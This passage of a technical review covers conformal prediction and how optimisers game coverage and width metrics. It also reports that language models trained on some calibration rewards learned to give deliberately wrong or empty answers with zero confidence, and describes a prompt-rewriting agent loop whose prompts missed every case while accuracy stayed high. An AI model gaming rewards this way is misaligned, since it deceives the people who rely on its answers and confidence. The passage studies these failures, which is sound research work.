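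Padding also cancels out when a model estimates the size of its own errors. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) describes a score that divides each error by this estimate. If a model makes all its estimates ten times too large, its scores are ten times too small, and so is the threshold that calibration sets from them. Multiplying that threshold by the estimate gives the same interval as before.

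An optimiser that finishes before calibration therefore can't affect marginal coverage, whether by padding its intervals or by making them too narrow. The only thing it can still improve is average width, either by predicting better or by changing how width is distributed between cases.

Several groups train models for this purpose. According to Liang and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues simulate the calibration step while training a classifier, so that it learns to produce small label sets after the real calibration. Bai and colleagues minimise average width subject to a coverage requirement, as do Kiyani and colleagues. Liang and colleagues note that these constrained methods guarantee coverage only approximately. Bai and colleagues also offer a version with an exact guarantee, but it needs a further split of the data.

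### Alice and Bob

*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a method with guaranteed coverage can produce shorter intervals than its competitors without learning anything about the outcome. This matters because it seems natural to choose among methods that guarantee coverage by picking the one with the shortest intervals.

In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years of a treatment and 80% within five. Two doctors, Alice and Bob, give each new patient an interval for the recovery time. Alice always reports zero to four years, which covers 60% of patients. Bob reports zero to five years with probability 0.75, and otherwise tells the patient that recovery will take zero years. He also covers 0.75 × 80% = 60% of patients, but his average width is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years instead of 4.

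Bob scores better on width even though a quarter of his patients get a useless answer. A patient who asks twice may also get two different answers.

Min and colleagues call the general method the Prejudicial Trick. It can be added to any conformal method and has one setting, p, between the nominal coverage, 1 − α, and 1. For each new case, the trick reports a single point with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, it reports the ordinary conformal interval at the higher coverage of (1 − α)/p. For a 90% target and p = 0.95, it reports a 94.7% interval 95% of the time, so overall coverage is 0.95 × 94.7% ≈ 90%. This is a milder form of the mixture of the whole number line and the empty set.

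### When the trick shortens intervals

Let G(u) be the average width of the ordinary intervals at coverage u. The trick shortens the average if

p × G((1 − α)/p) < G(1 − α).

Dividing both sides by 1 − α shows that width per unit of coverage must be lower at the higher coverage level. If G is smooth, some value of p works whenever the last small increase in coverage adds less width per unit of coverage than the average. For Alice's patients, the first 60 percentage points of coverage add four years of width, or 0.067 years each, while the next 20 add only one year, or 0.05 years each.

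Min and colleagues prove that the trick always fails for normally distributed errors. With such errors, each additional percentage point of coverage requires a larger increase in width than the one before. The table compares three kinds of error at a 90% target with p = 0.95.

| Errors | Width at 90% | Width at 94.7% | Average width with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error below r with probability r², for r from 0 to 1 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
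| Standard normal | 3.29 | 3.88 | 3.68 |
| Standard normal, predictions off by 10 | 22.56 | 23.24 | 22.08 |

The first row is an example from Min and colleagues in which the trick works. In the third row, the model is biased, so almost every outcome is about 10 units from the prediction. A symmetric interval contains few outcomes until it is about 20 units wide, and then a little more width is enough to contain nearly all of them. Reporting a point 5% of the time therefore saves more width than the wider intervals add.

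### Results on real data

Min and colleagues tested the trick on ten regression datasets with a 90% coverage target. To imitate a model that fits badly, they added a constant of 5 to 20 to the labels, though in an appendix they describe adding it to the network's outputs. Either change shifts the errors as in the third row above. The table shows seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Added bias | Ordinary width | Width with the trick | Change |
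|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 5 | 10.14 | 9.63 | −5.0% |
| CONCRETE | 5 | 10.32 | 9.87 | −4.4% |
| BIKE | 10 | 20.46 | 19.59 | −4.3% |
| BIO | 10 | 21.13 | 20.44 | −3.3% |
| MEPS-19 | 20 | 42.34 | 41.92 | −1.0% |
| FACEBOOK-1 | 10 | 20.81 | 20.80 | 0.0% |
| FACEBOOK-2 | 10 | 20.97 | 21.01 | +0.2% |

Coverage stayed within about one percentage point of the ordinary method's. Min and colleagues report shorter intervals on nine of the ten datasets, but the difference on FACEBOOK-1 is 0.01, with a standard error of 0.18, and three other gains are about the size of their standard errors. With four times the bias, the intervals became 3% to 4% shorter on all ten datasets.

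Every ordinary width in the table is slightly more than twice the added bias, so the bias accounts for nearly all of the width. On BIKE, the trick reduces the width by 0.87, while removing the bias would reduce it from 20.46 to about 0.6 if the underlying errors are roughly normal. The experiment shows that the trick can come out ahead when methods are compared on coverage and width, but not how often this would happen with a well-fitted model.

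Checking for intervals of zero width would not reliably catch the trick. When Min and colleagues used small intervals instead of single points, the average width still fell on all ten datasets. Checking coverage by group can even make the trick look better. On BIKE, coverage in the lowest-coverage month rose from 82.6% to 85.7%, because the wider intervals gained more coverage there than the single points lost.

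Min and colleagues also applied the trick to image classifiers, again with added bias, and it improved seven of ten efficiency criteria from earlier work by Vovk and colleagues. For one network, ResNet-50, the average number of labels in a set fell from 302 to 290. The three criteria that got worse all add up p-values, which measure how well each label fits the calibration data, so emptying a few sets doesn't improve them. For regression, the trick doesn't improve the interval score either, because that score is convex in the endpoints.

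### Interval stability and what it misses

Min and colleagues propose a further check, which they call interval stability. To calculate it, they run a method several times on the same case with the same calibration set, take the variance of the interval width, and average that variance over cases. Despite the name, a higher value means less stable intervals. On the ten datasets, the value was 0 for ordinary split conformal prediction and between 0.58 and 1.26 for the trick.

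A method can have a high value without gaming. Localized conformal prediction uses a second model to make intervals wider for harder cases, and its widths change when that model is retrained. Its values ranged from 0.01 to 1.41, and on two datasets they were higher than the trick's. Min and colleagues do not call this gaming. They recommend reporting interval stability alongside coverage and width, so that readers can see how much the results depend on chance.

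Interval stability is 0 by design for deterministic methods, which makes the check easy to avoid. Bob could replace the random draw with the last two digits of a patient's record number, and report zero years whenever those digits were between 00 and 24. If record numbers are unrelated to recovery, his coverage and average width would not change. Each patient would get the same answer every time, so interval stability would be 0.

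A deterministic rule can also do more damage than a random one, because it can leave particular kinds of cases uncovered. Suppose 5% of the commuter's drives are in snow, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and the rest have a standard deviation of 1 minute. A model that estimates its own error size could output almost zero for the snow drives. Their scores would then be large enough to fill the top 5% of the ranking, and calibration would set the threshold to cover 94.7% of the ordinary drives.

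| Rule | Coverage, ordinary / snow | Overall coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for each kind | 90% / 90% | 90% | 8.06 | 10.1 |
| Snow drives abandoned | 94.7% / 0% | 90% | 3.68 | 28.0 |

The second rule has the lowest possible average width at 90% marginal coverage, so training a model for short conformal intervals directly rewards it. Unlike the random trick, it works with normal errors and unbiased predictions. Split conformal prediction correctly guarantees its overall coverage, and interval stability is 0. The interval score does detect the problem, because misses on the snow drives are so large.

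### Coverage for each kind of case

If the commuter knows that snow matters, they can calibrate the snow drives separately. Each group then gets its own threshold and 90% guarantee, but it also needs its own held-out cases.

Someone still has to choose the groups. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), examines a method that predicts salaries with equal coverage for men and women. But when they divided people into ten salary bands, low-paid women had lower coverage than low-paid men. They prove that coverage cannot be equal for men and women both overall and within each salary band if salary is related to gender and coverage varies with salary.

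Wang and colleagues' own method gives men and women equal coverage within each band. It then chooses each band's coverage to minimise average width, while keeping average coverage across the bands at 90%. The optimiser can't lower coverage for just one gender within a band, but it can still lower coverage for the bands that are hardest to predict. Wang and colleagues accept this because they expect high coverage of extreme salaries to require intervals too wide to be useful.

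Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every exact combination of features is not a practical alternative, because it leads to the infinite intervals in Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof. Min and colleagues note that Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) had already used a randomised method much like the trick to study how conditional coverage affects interval width.

A weaker guarantee is possible for groups that nobody has named, if they are not too small. If the overall miss rate is 0.5%, a group that makes up 5% of cases can have a miss rate of at most 10%, even if every miss falls in that group. Overall coverage of 99.5% therefore guarantees at least 90% coverage for every group of that size. For standard normal errors, raising overall coverage from 90% to 99.5% increases the interval width from 3.29 to 5.61. A finite interval at 99.5% coverage also requires at least 199 calibration cases.

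### Reusing the calibration set

The guarantee also assumes that nobody used the calibration cases to build or choose the model. Reusing one calibration set for many forecasts from a fixed model is a minor problem, because the forecasts only share that set's sampling error. Balinsky and Balinsky (2025), in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?*, propose a correction for such reuse that preserves the desired coverage with high probability.

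Searching is more harmful. If a developer repeatedly changes a model, recalibrates it on the same cases and keeps the version with the narrowest intervals, this favours lucky candidates, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But the hit rate on those cases no longer helps to tell the candidates apart, because calibration sets it to about 90% for every version.

Liang and colleagues measured this with 400 models that predict a property of proteins, using 500 calibration cases and a 90% target. They also tested several corrections. The best single model, calibrated without any selection, produced intervals with an average width of 14.01.

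| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the narrowest, no correction | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Choose the narrowest, with a higher nominal coverage | 99.2% | 19.76 |
| Choose on half the cases, calibrate on the other half | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Include the new case in the choice | 89.9% | 14.18 |

Coverage fell further with fewer calibration cases. In four simulations with 100 cases and 1,600 models, choosing the model with the narrowest intervals reduced coverage to between 80% and 85%. With only two models to choose from, coverage stayed at about 89%.

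The correction in the second row comes from Yang and Kuchibhotla's formula for the greatest possible loss of coverage, which grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks as the calibration set grows. For the protein data, the formula guarantees only about 80% coverage without a correction, so raising the nominal coverage to compensate makes the intervals much wider than necessary. The formula also assumes that the models do not depend on the calibration cases, which is not true when a search uses each result to design the next model.

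The method in the last row, by Liang and colleagues, removes the bias without splitting the data. For each possible outcome of the new case, it adds the case to the calibration set as if that outcome had occurred and again chooses the model with the narrowest intervals. The outcome stays in the reported range if the chosen model's interval contains it. The new case now affects the choice of model in the same way as the calibration cases, which restores the ranking argument. But the list of models still has to be fixed before anyone sees the calibration cases.

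Choosing a different model for each new case can be much worse. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of forecasters. For each case, one of them, chosen at random, reports an empty set and the others report the whole range. With ten forecasters, each covers 90% of outcomes, but anyone who always picks the shortest report gets the empty set every time and covers nothing.

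They solve this by choosing at random, with a limit on how strongly the choice can depend on width. If the limit lets selection at most double the miss rate, ten forecasters with 95% coverage each give at least 90% coverage after selection. The rule can then avoid the five widest reports, but it can't always pick the shortest. Always picking the shortest would require 99% coverage from each forecaster to guarantee the same 90%.

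Collecting a new calibration set for every attempt doesn't help if the developer keeps only the most convenient result. Papamichalis and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on 20 different sets and kept the version with the lowest coverage, which averaged 89.2% against a target of 90%. Under their formula for the distribution of coverage, the same selection with sets of 100 cases would lower it to roughly 84%. Their solution is to round the threshold up to the next point on a grid fixed in advance, so that different calibration sets usually lead to the same classifier. At one setting, this made the predicted label sets 19% larger.

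The most serious failures occur when the model is fitted to the calibration cases. *Calibration Count Reuse* (2026) constructs an example with 20 labels and a classifier that is always right, with 91% confidence in its answer. After the method invalidly reuses 200 calibration cases, its label sets contain the right label only 0.27% of the time, against a 90% target. The method had used those cases to set quotas for the labels, which left too little room for the new case's label.

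*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the worst-case coverage when calibration cases are reused in problems with several stages, such as setting stock levels at a series of warehouses. Refitting a model to old calibration cases can make their errors unusually small, so those errors fill the lowest places in the ranking. If u of the calibration cases are reused, f are new and the threshold is the r-th smallest error, worst-case coverage is (r − u)/(f + 1), or zero if r is below u.

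With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the usual threshold is the 90th smallest error. If 50 of the cases are reused, coverage can fall to 80%, but raising the threshold to the 95th smallest error restores the guarantee. If 90 are reused, coverage can fall to zero. If all 99 are reused, only an infinite interval guarantees 90% coverage.

Yang and colleagues instead use a new set of calibration cases at each stage, so the model can learn from all the earlier ones. In a simulation with three stages, this gave 81.98% coverage against a target of 81.82%. But the calibration cases needed add up across stages, whereas models that are never refitted can share one set. An optimiser that recalibrates after every change would therefore need new data each time to keep the same guarantee.

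## Experiments: reinforcement learning and automated search

Reinforcement learning can use the hit rate directly, without the smoothing that PIVEN needed for gradient training. It tries several outputs, scores each one and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward must still discourage needlessly wide intervals.

### TabCon's design

*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* presents TabCon, a model that takes a table of data and outputs confidence intervals. Each interval is for an average, such as the mean drive time on rainy mornings, not for a single drive.

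An existing model, TabPFN-v3, supplies the best estimate of that average, and its weights stay fixed. Three smaller networks predict how far off the estimate is likely to be. TabCon's developers trained the first, a general network, on 50,000 simulated datasets of many types, then ranked the types by the coverage of its intervals. They trained an expansion specialist mainly on the lowest-coverage third of the types and a shrinkage specialist mainly on the highest-coverage third.

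A router mixes the three predictions for each new dataset, always dropping the one with the smallest weight. Reinforcement learning trains only this router, on another 100,000 simulated datasets. The router produces several mixtures for each dataset, and a mixture becomes more likely if its reward is higher than the average reward of the others.

### Six terms in the reward

To discourage padding without causing undercoverage, TabCon's reward combines six terms.

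| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Rewards intervals shorter than the general network's | 1 |
| Interval score | Rewards a better weighted interval score than the general network's | 0.5 |
| Coverage | Penalises hit rates too far above or below the nominal coverage | 1 |
| Tail balance | Penalises too many misses on one side | 1 |
| Severe undercoverage | Adds a penalty for the worst shortfalls | 1 |
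| Excess width | Penalises widening beyond a budget | 1 |

The paper's main text describes only four components. One of these, a penalty for coverage worse than the general network's, does not appear in the detailed formula.

The coverage term ignores small deviations, to allow for sampling noise. Its weight adjusts during training, much like a Lagrange multiplier, to penalise errors more heavily at nominal levels where coverage is still wrong. Half of the penalty uses weights shared by all datasets, and half uses weights specific to a difficulty group, so the router can't easily make up for undercoverage on hard datasets by overcovering easy ones. The severe-undercoverage term focuses on the worst fifth of cases, and counts any shortfall beyond a moving threshold five times.

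At any given price, the coverage penalty stops growing once the intervals contain everything, whereas the width terms keep growing.

### The excess-width penalty

The basic width term already makes widening costly. If a mixture's intervals are 40% wider than the general network's, it subtracts 0.40 from the reward. The excess-width term adds a second charge:

max(0, width ratio − 1 − budget) × coverage weight.

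The width ratio compares the mixture's intervals with the general network's. The budget is 0 for easy datasets, 3% for medium ones and 25% for hard ones, where the general network is more likely to need correcting. The coverage weight falls when the hit rate is too low, because wider intervals may then be appropriate, but it never falls below 0.25.

The table shows the combined penalty from both width terms for intervals that are 40% wider at every nominal level, assuming the coverage weight is 1 when coverage is adequate.

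| Difficulty | Budget | Width beyond budget | Charge, adequate coverage | Charge, coverage short, lowest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 3% | 37% | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Hard | 25% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Widening intervals within the budget incurs a penalty, but a smaller one than widening them beyond it. Without the lower limit on the coverage weight, a router whose coverage was below target could widen its intervals far beyond its budget and incur only the basic penalty.

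As a side effect, the coverage weight rises as coverage recovers. On an easy dataset, the width penalty for a router that has widened its intervals by 40% would rise from as little as 0.50 to 0.80 once coverage is adequate. The penalties for undercoverage have to be large enough to outweigh this increase.

Measuring width as a ratio to the general network's width avoids the problem of units that affects a fixed width penalty. The router can't inflate the general network's width, because that network is frozen. The point estimates also come from a frozen model, so the router can't make them worse to justify wide intervals, which is a loophole in penalties based on the ratio of width to error.

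The router has little room to pad its intervals in any case. Each quantile of a mixture lies between the lowest and highest of the corresponding quantiles in its components, so the router can't produce an interval that extends beyond the outermost endpoints of its three networks' intervals. This is a useful safeguard, but it makes TabCon a weak test of whether width penalties restrain an optimiser that could choose any interval.

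### Coverage and width at the 95% level

TabCon's developers compared it with five other methods:

- Linear fits a straight-line model and uses the textbook formula for its confidence intervals.
- RFF uses the same formula with added features that can represent curves.
- Bootstrap runs TabPFN-v3 on 50 resampled versions of the data and measures how much its estimates vary.
- PI takes the prediction interval from TabPFN-v3 and uses it as a confidence interval.
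- AMP simulates further data from TabPFN-v3's predictions to see how the estimate might change.

The table gives coverage and average interval width at 95% nominal coverage. "Familiar" datasets come from the same general family as the training data, and "unfamiliar" ones use kinds of function absent from that data. The stress tests add difficulties such as outliers or sudden jumps. The last column is for datasets that combine features from 13 real datasets with simulated outcomes.

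| Method | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Stress tests | Real features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabCon | 95.5%, 2.68 | 95.3%, 1.93 | 95.6%, 1.86 | 96.5%, 1.07 |
| AMP | 93.7%, 3.96 | 93.5%, 2.07 | 97.3%, 3.27 | 98.2%, 2.41 |
| PI | 97.9%, 4.03 | 97.0%, 2.18 | 99.0%, 3.21 | 99.5%, 2.65 |
| Bootstrap | 59.4%, 0.92 | 68.2%, 0.81 | 69.7%, 0.67 | 73.3%, 0.41 |
| RFF | 85.1%, 4.05 | 80.3%, 2.50 | 73.8%, 2.64 | 62.4%, 0.75 |
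| Linear | 86.5%, 8.57 | 68.1%, 2.54 | 76.7%, 6.93 | 53.8%, 78.03 |

TabCon's coverage is closest to 95% in every column, and its intervals are the shortest among the methods that reach 95%. The comparison with PI somewhat favours TabCon, because a prediction interval also has to allow for the variation of single outcomes around their average. AMP is a fairer comparison because it targets the same quantity as TabCon, and its intervals are 7% to 126% longer.

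The averages don't show that some intervals are padded. On the 13 datasets with real features, TabCon's coverage ranges from 92.3% to 99.4% and exceeds 99% on three of them. If the estimation errors were normal, intervals with 99% coverage would be about 31% wider than 95% intervals. In the stress tests, coverage ranges from 94.0% to 98.4%. On data with almost no noise, PI has higher coverage than TabCon (98.0% against 95.2%) with slightly narrower intervals.

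At 90% nominal coverage, TabCon covers between 90.4% and 93.3% in the four settings, and its intervals are again the shortest of those that reach the target.

### What the TabCon experiments leave untested

All these results depend on simulation. Checking whether an interval contains the true average requires knowing that average, which is known here only because the developers wrote the formula that generated the outcomes. Even for the 13 real datasets, they replaced the recorded outcomes with simulated ones. The training reward also requires the true average, so nobody could train the router this way on ordinary data, which contain only noisy individual outcomes.

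The main ablation, which removes parts of the system to see what they contribute, compares training stages. One version uses only the general network, and another uses the router as it was before reinforcement learning. Both have average coverage close to 95%, but their coverage is clearly too high or too low on several types of data. Reinforcement learning brings coverage closer to 95% by lowering it where it was too high and raising it where it was too low.

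This is evidence for the reward as a whole, not for any single term. The paper's additional results cover individual datasets, other nominal levels and running time, but none removes a reward term. TabCon therefore doesn't show how wide the intervals would become if the reward depended on coverage alone, or how much of the improvement comes from the excess-width penalty.

### Padding and collapse in language models

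The same kind of padding can occur when a model reports a list instead of an interval. The system in *PRISM* (2026) tries to recover a language model's instructions from its internal activations. The reward gives credit for each recovered instruction and deducts points for unsupported ones. A long list of paraphrases would escape that deduction because every item has some basis in a real instruction.

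*PRISM* therefore adds a length penalty with a margin on both sides of the true number of instructions. If there are four true instructions, a report can list between two and six items without a penalty. Each item beyond six lowers the reward by 0.15, so a ten-item report loses 0.6 from a maximum reward of 1. A report with fewer than two items also loses points, which discourages the model from merging many instructions into one. Like TabCon's budgets, the margin allows some excess, but the right length must be available for scoring.

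Reinforcement learning can also make intervals too narrow if the reward has no term for uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) has a language model predict a number several times, and measures uncertainty by the spread of its answers. If the answers have mean m and standard deviation s, their average squared error for an outcome y is (m − y)² + s². A reward based on squared error therefore always favours less spread, even when the model should be uncertain.

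In the paper's experiments, coverage of 90% intervals missed the target by 0.42 on average with the squared-error reward. Most of that must be undercoverage, because coverage can exceed 90% by at most 0.10. The average error was 0.15 with ordinary supervised training and 0.03 with a reward based on the whole distribution of answers. The paper measured all three after a separate step that recalibrated the variance, so the figures do not show the effect of the reward alone.

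### Answering wrongly on purpose

Adding a term for calibration can create a different loophole. If a language model is rewarded only for how accurately it states its confidence in its answers, it can achieve perfect calibration by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. It resembles a forecaster adding noise to its point forecasts until they are as inaccurate as its wide intervals imply. The model doesn't have to fail every time. If it had a 60% chance of being right, it could answer with gibberish half the time, report 30% confidence every time, and still be perfectly calibrated.

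Their rewards use two functions of the stated confidence c, which are f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Several are based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Others use the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. With a weight of k on the Brier score and 1 point for a correct answer,

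f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc².

The table shows the expected reward for a model that does its best and reports its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets a reward of 0 under every scheme, so the model can expect more reward from answering wrongly on purpose wherever the value in the table is negative.

| Reward | 25% chance of being right | 60% chance | 75% chance | Failing pays below |
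|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Never |
| Brier score only | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.19 | 100% |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 65% |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 50% |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.56 | Never |

Tan and colleagues call a scheme strictly non-hackable if it meets three conditions. First, higher confidence must increase the reward when the answer is right and reduce it when the answer is wrong. Second, reporting the honest confidence must give a higher expected reward than any other report. Third, the expected reward for honest reporting must rise with the chance of being right, so that a model always gains by improving its answer.

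A scheme that meets the first two conditions also meets the third if, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. This is because the expected reward for honest reporting grows at a rate of f(c) − g(c), which is smallest at zero since f rises with confidence and g falls. For the Brier schemes, this rate is 1 − k at zero, so the weight k on the Brier score can't be more than 1.

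The log score fails this test at any weight, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. But a small weight makes the problem negligible. At a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the gap is negative only below a confidence of 1/203, and a developer can prevent this by not allowing such extreme reports.

### Which rewards models exploited

Tan and colleagues trained three small language models with these rewards. The table gives the accuracy of one, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from supplied passages. The modified version removes two passages at random, so the model sometimes lacks the evidence it needs. DeepMath and BigMath contain mathematics problems.

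| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% | 65.7% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 64.7% |
| Correctness plus log score, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% | 65.4% |
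| Correctness plus Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% | 65.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 64.4% |

The results mostly follow the theory. On modified HotpotQA, doubling the weight on the Brier score cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, relative to training for correctness alone. The model mainly abandoned questions it was likely to get wrong anyway, sometimes answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. There was almost no change on ordinary HotpotQA, so a developer who tested only on that dataset could have missed the effect.

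On DeepMath, both hackable rewards led the model to give up on nearly every problem. It may have started training with too low a chance of success for honest attempts to earn more reward than giving up, and so never learned to do better. Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions for hacking to future work.

A non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee good training either, because the definition describes the best strategy, which training may not find. The hybrid scheme, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), meets all three conditions, but training with it gave 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53% from rewarding correctness alone.

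Reward schemes with the same best strategy can also lead to different errors. If the true chance of being right is 60%, reporting either 40% or 80% instead lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under the Brier scheme with a weight of 1. Under the hybrid scheme, the reduction is 0.077 for reporting 80% and 0.038 for reporting 40%. In the experiments, schemes that penalised overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less overconfident models, and training for correctness alone produced the most overconfident ones.

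### RLCR

The Brier scheme with a weight of 1 comes from an earlier method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that RLCR encourages correct answers and honest confidence. They also prove that a reward for correctness can be large enough to prevent deliberate failure if the calibration score is bounded, as the Brier score is.

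They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on modified HotpotQA and tested it on questions that included all the necessary passages. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by stated confidence.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 |
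| Correctness plus log score | 59.5% | 0.07 |
| Brier score only, whole response | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Brier score only, confidence part of the response | 62.0% | 0.08 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other datasets, accuracy was slightly higher with RLCR than with the correctness reward (56.2% against 53.9%), but RLCR's calibration error was still 0.21.

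With the Brier score alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. The last row shows another way to prevent this. Damani and colleagues started from a model already trained for accuracy and applied the calibration reward only to the part of the response that analyses and states its confidence, so the reward did not directly train the model's answers, much as TabCon's router cannot change its point estimates.

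The log score caused the model to give up on a simpler task, though not on HotpotQA. In the simpler task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the log score, it gave an invalid answer and zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. At such low odds of being right, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward under the log score.

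Damani and colleagues suggest that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model. The choice of test questions may also have hidden some of the hacking, since a model that gives up only when evidence is missing would do well on questions with all the evidence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model that Tan and colleagues trained with the log score fell to 20% even on the easy questions in modified HotpotQA.

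The interval score can't be gamed this way, but a developer who adds a separate calibration term to it has to check that better forecasts still receive a higher reward.

### Agents that rewrite prompts

Some optimisers change a model's instructions or code rather than its weights. A language model reads the errors from the last attempt, proposes an edit and tests the result. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, studied such a loop at Massachusetts General Hospital. Its task was to detect whether a doctor's note mentioned a symptom, so there were no intervals, but the failure is similar to coverage gaming.

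The Pythia system started with only the name of the symptom as its prompt. In each round, one agent classified 200 notes, other agents explained the errors, and another rewrote the prompt. The loop had target levels for sensitivity (the share of true cases it found) and specificity (the share of other notes it correctly rejected), and ran for up to seven rounds. If a new prompt lowered F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, the loop went back to the previous prompt.

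For brain fog after COVID-19, which appeared in 3% of notes, sensitivity on a separate set of 200 notes swung between 0% and 100%. In the third and sixth rounds, the prompt missed every case, yet accuracy was between 95% and 97%. Labelling every note negative would give 97% accuracy.

At the opposite extreme in the study, a list of search terms compiled by experts flagged every note as brain fog, which gave it perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. This is equivalent to reporting the whole number line as an interval. The list's F1 was only 0.058, because F1 falls when most of the flagged notes are wrong.

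The research group's web article, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (CLAI, 2026), says the loop learned to raise its scores by becoming more conservative. The paper supports a narrower conclusion. Accuracy concealed the failure but did not cause it, because Pythia was not optimising accuracy. The loop overcorrected for one kind of error and then for the other. With only about six true cases among 200 notes, finding or missing one changed sensitivity by about 17 percentage points.

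Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. One added a guiding agent that redirected the loop when results stopped improving. For brain fog, this raised F1 to 0.47 on the notes used for development, but F1 on the separate notes fell to zero. The other remedy ran all seven rounds, then chose the prompt with the best F1 on the development notes. This avoided the collapse, but the chosen prompt scored 0.25 on the separate notes, where the prompt from the second round would have scored 0.44.

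### Automated search over interval forecasts

Choosing the best round afterwards would help an interval forecaster only if the criterion penalises width. An agent that can edit forecasting code and has a target hit rate of at least 90% may meet it by changing one line to triple every interval's width. Choosing the version with the highest hit rate would then favour the widest intervals.

There seems to be no documented case of an automated prompt or code search that widened its intervals in this way. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a developer who records only the hit rate would see the widening as an improvement. Some widening would also be justified, because language models tend to give intervals that are too narrow, as the title of *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) suggests. A developer can't tell from the hit rate alone whether an agent widened only the intervals that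 were too narrow or all of them.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest example, EvoForesight, a system that improves its own forecasts of real events. It learns from resolved forecasts by updating its model's weights through reinforcement learning and by writing reusable instructions based on past attempts. Its numerical forecasts are graded with a weighted interval score, so making the intervals needlessly wide would worsen the score.

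The table compares EvoForesight's relative weighted interval score with that of the best competing system using the same language model. Lower is better.

| Language model | EvoForesight | Best competing system |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.737 | 0.871 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.865 | 0.909 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.835 | 0.823 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.900 | 0.893 |

The paper describes EvoForesight's intervals as tighter than the strongest competitor's for the first two models. The score doesn't establish this, because widening intervals that were too narrow can also improve it. The comparison includes neither hit rates nor widths, so we can't tell which happened.

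## Observation: intervals given by language models

Whether a rise in coverage counts as gaming depends on how wide the intervals were to begin with. Several research groups have asked language models for intervals without training them to reach a coverage target, and most of the models gave intervals that were too narrow.

### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* introduces FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is 10¹³. Every answer is a whole power of ten. The model reports two whole numbers, L and U, to give the interval from 10^L to 10^U.

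The paper tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model on 500 questions, at nominal coverages of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking for more coverage made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Rounding can't explain the shortfall, because a calibrated interval whose endpoints must be whole powers of ten usually covers slightly more than the nominal level.

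### The interval score on a logarithmic scale

The ordinary interval score would be almost useless here because it penalises absolute width. Suppose a model answers 10¹² to 10¹⁴ for the pennies, and 1 to 10⁶ for the force of a tennis serve in newtons, where the true value is 10³. The penny interval is about a hundred million times as wide, so it would dominate the average score, even though it is much more precise in relative terms.

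FermiEval therefore applies the score to logarithms:

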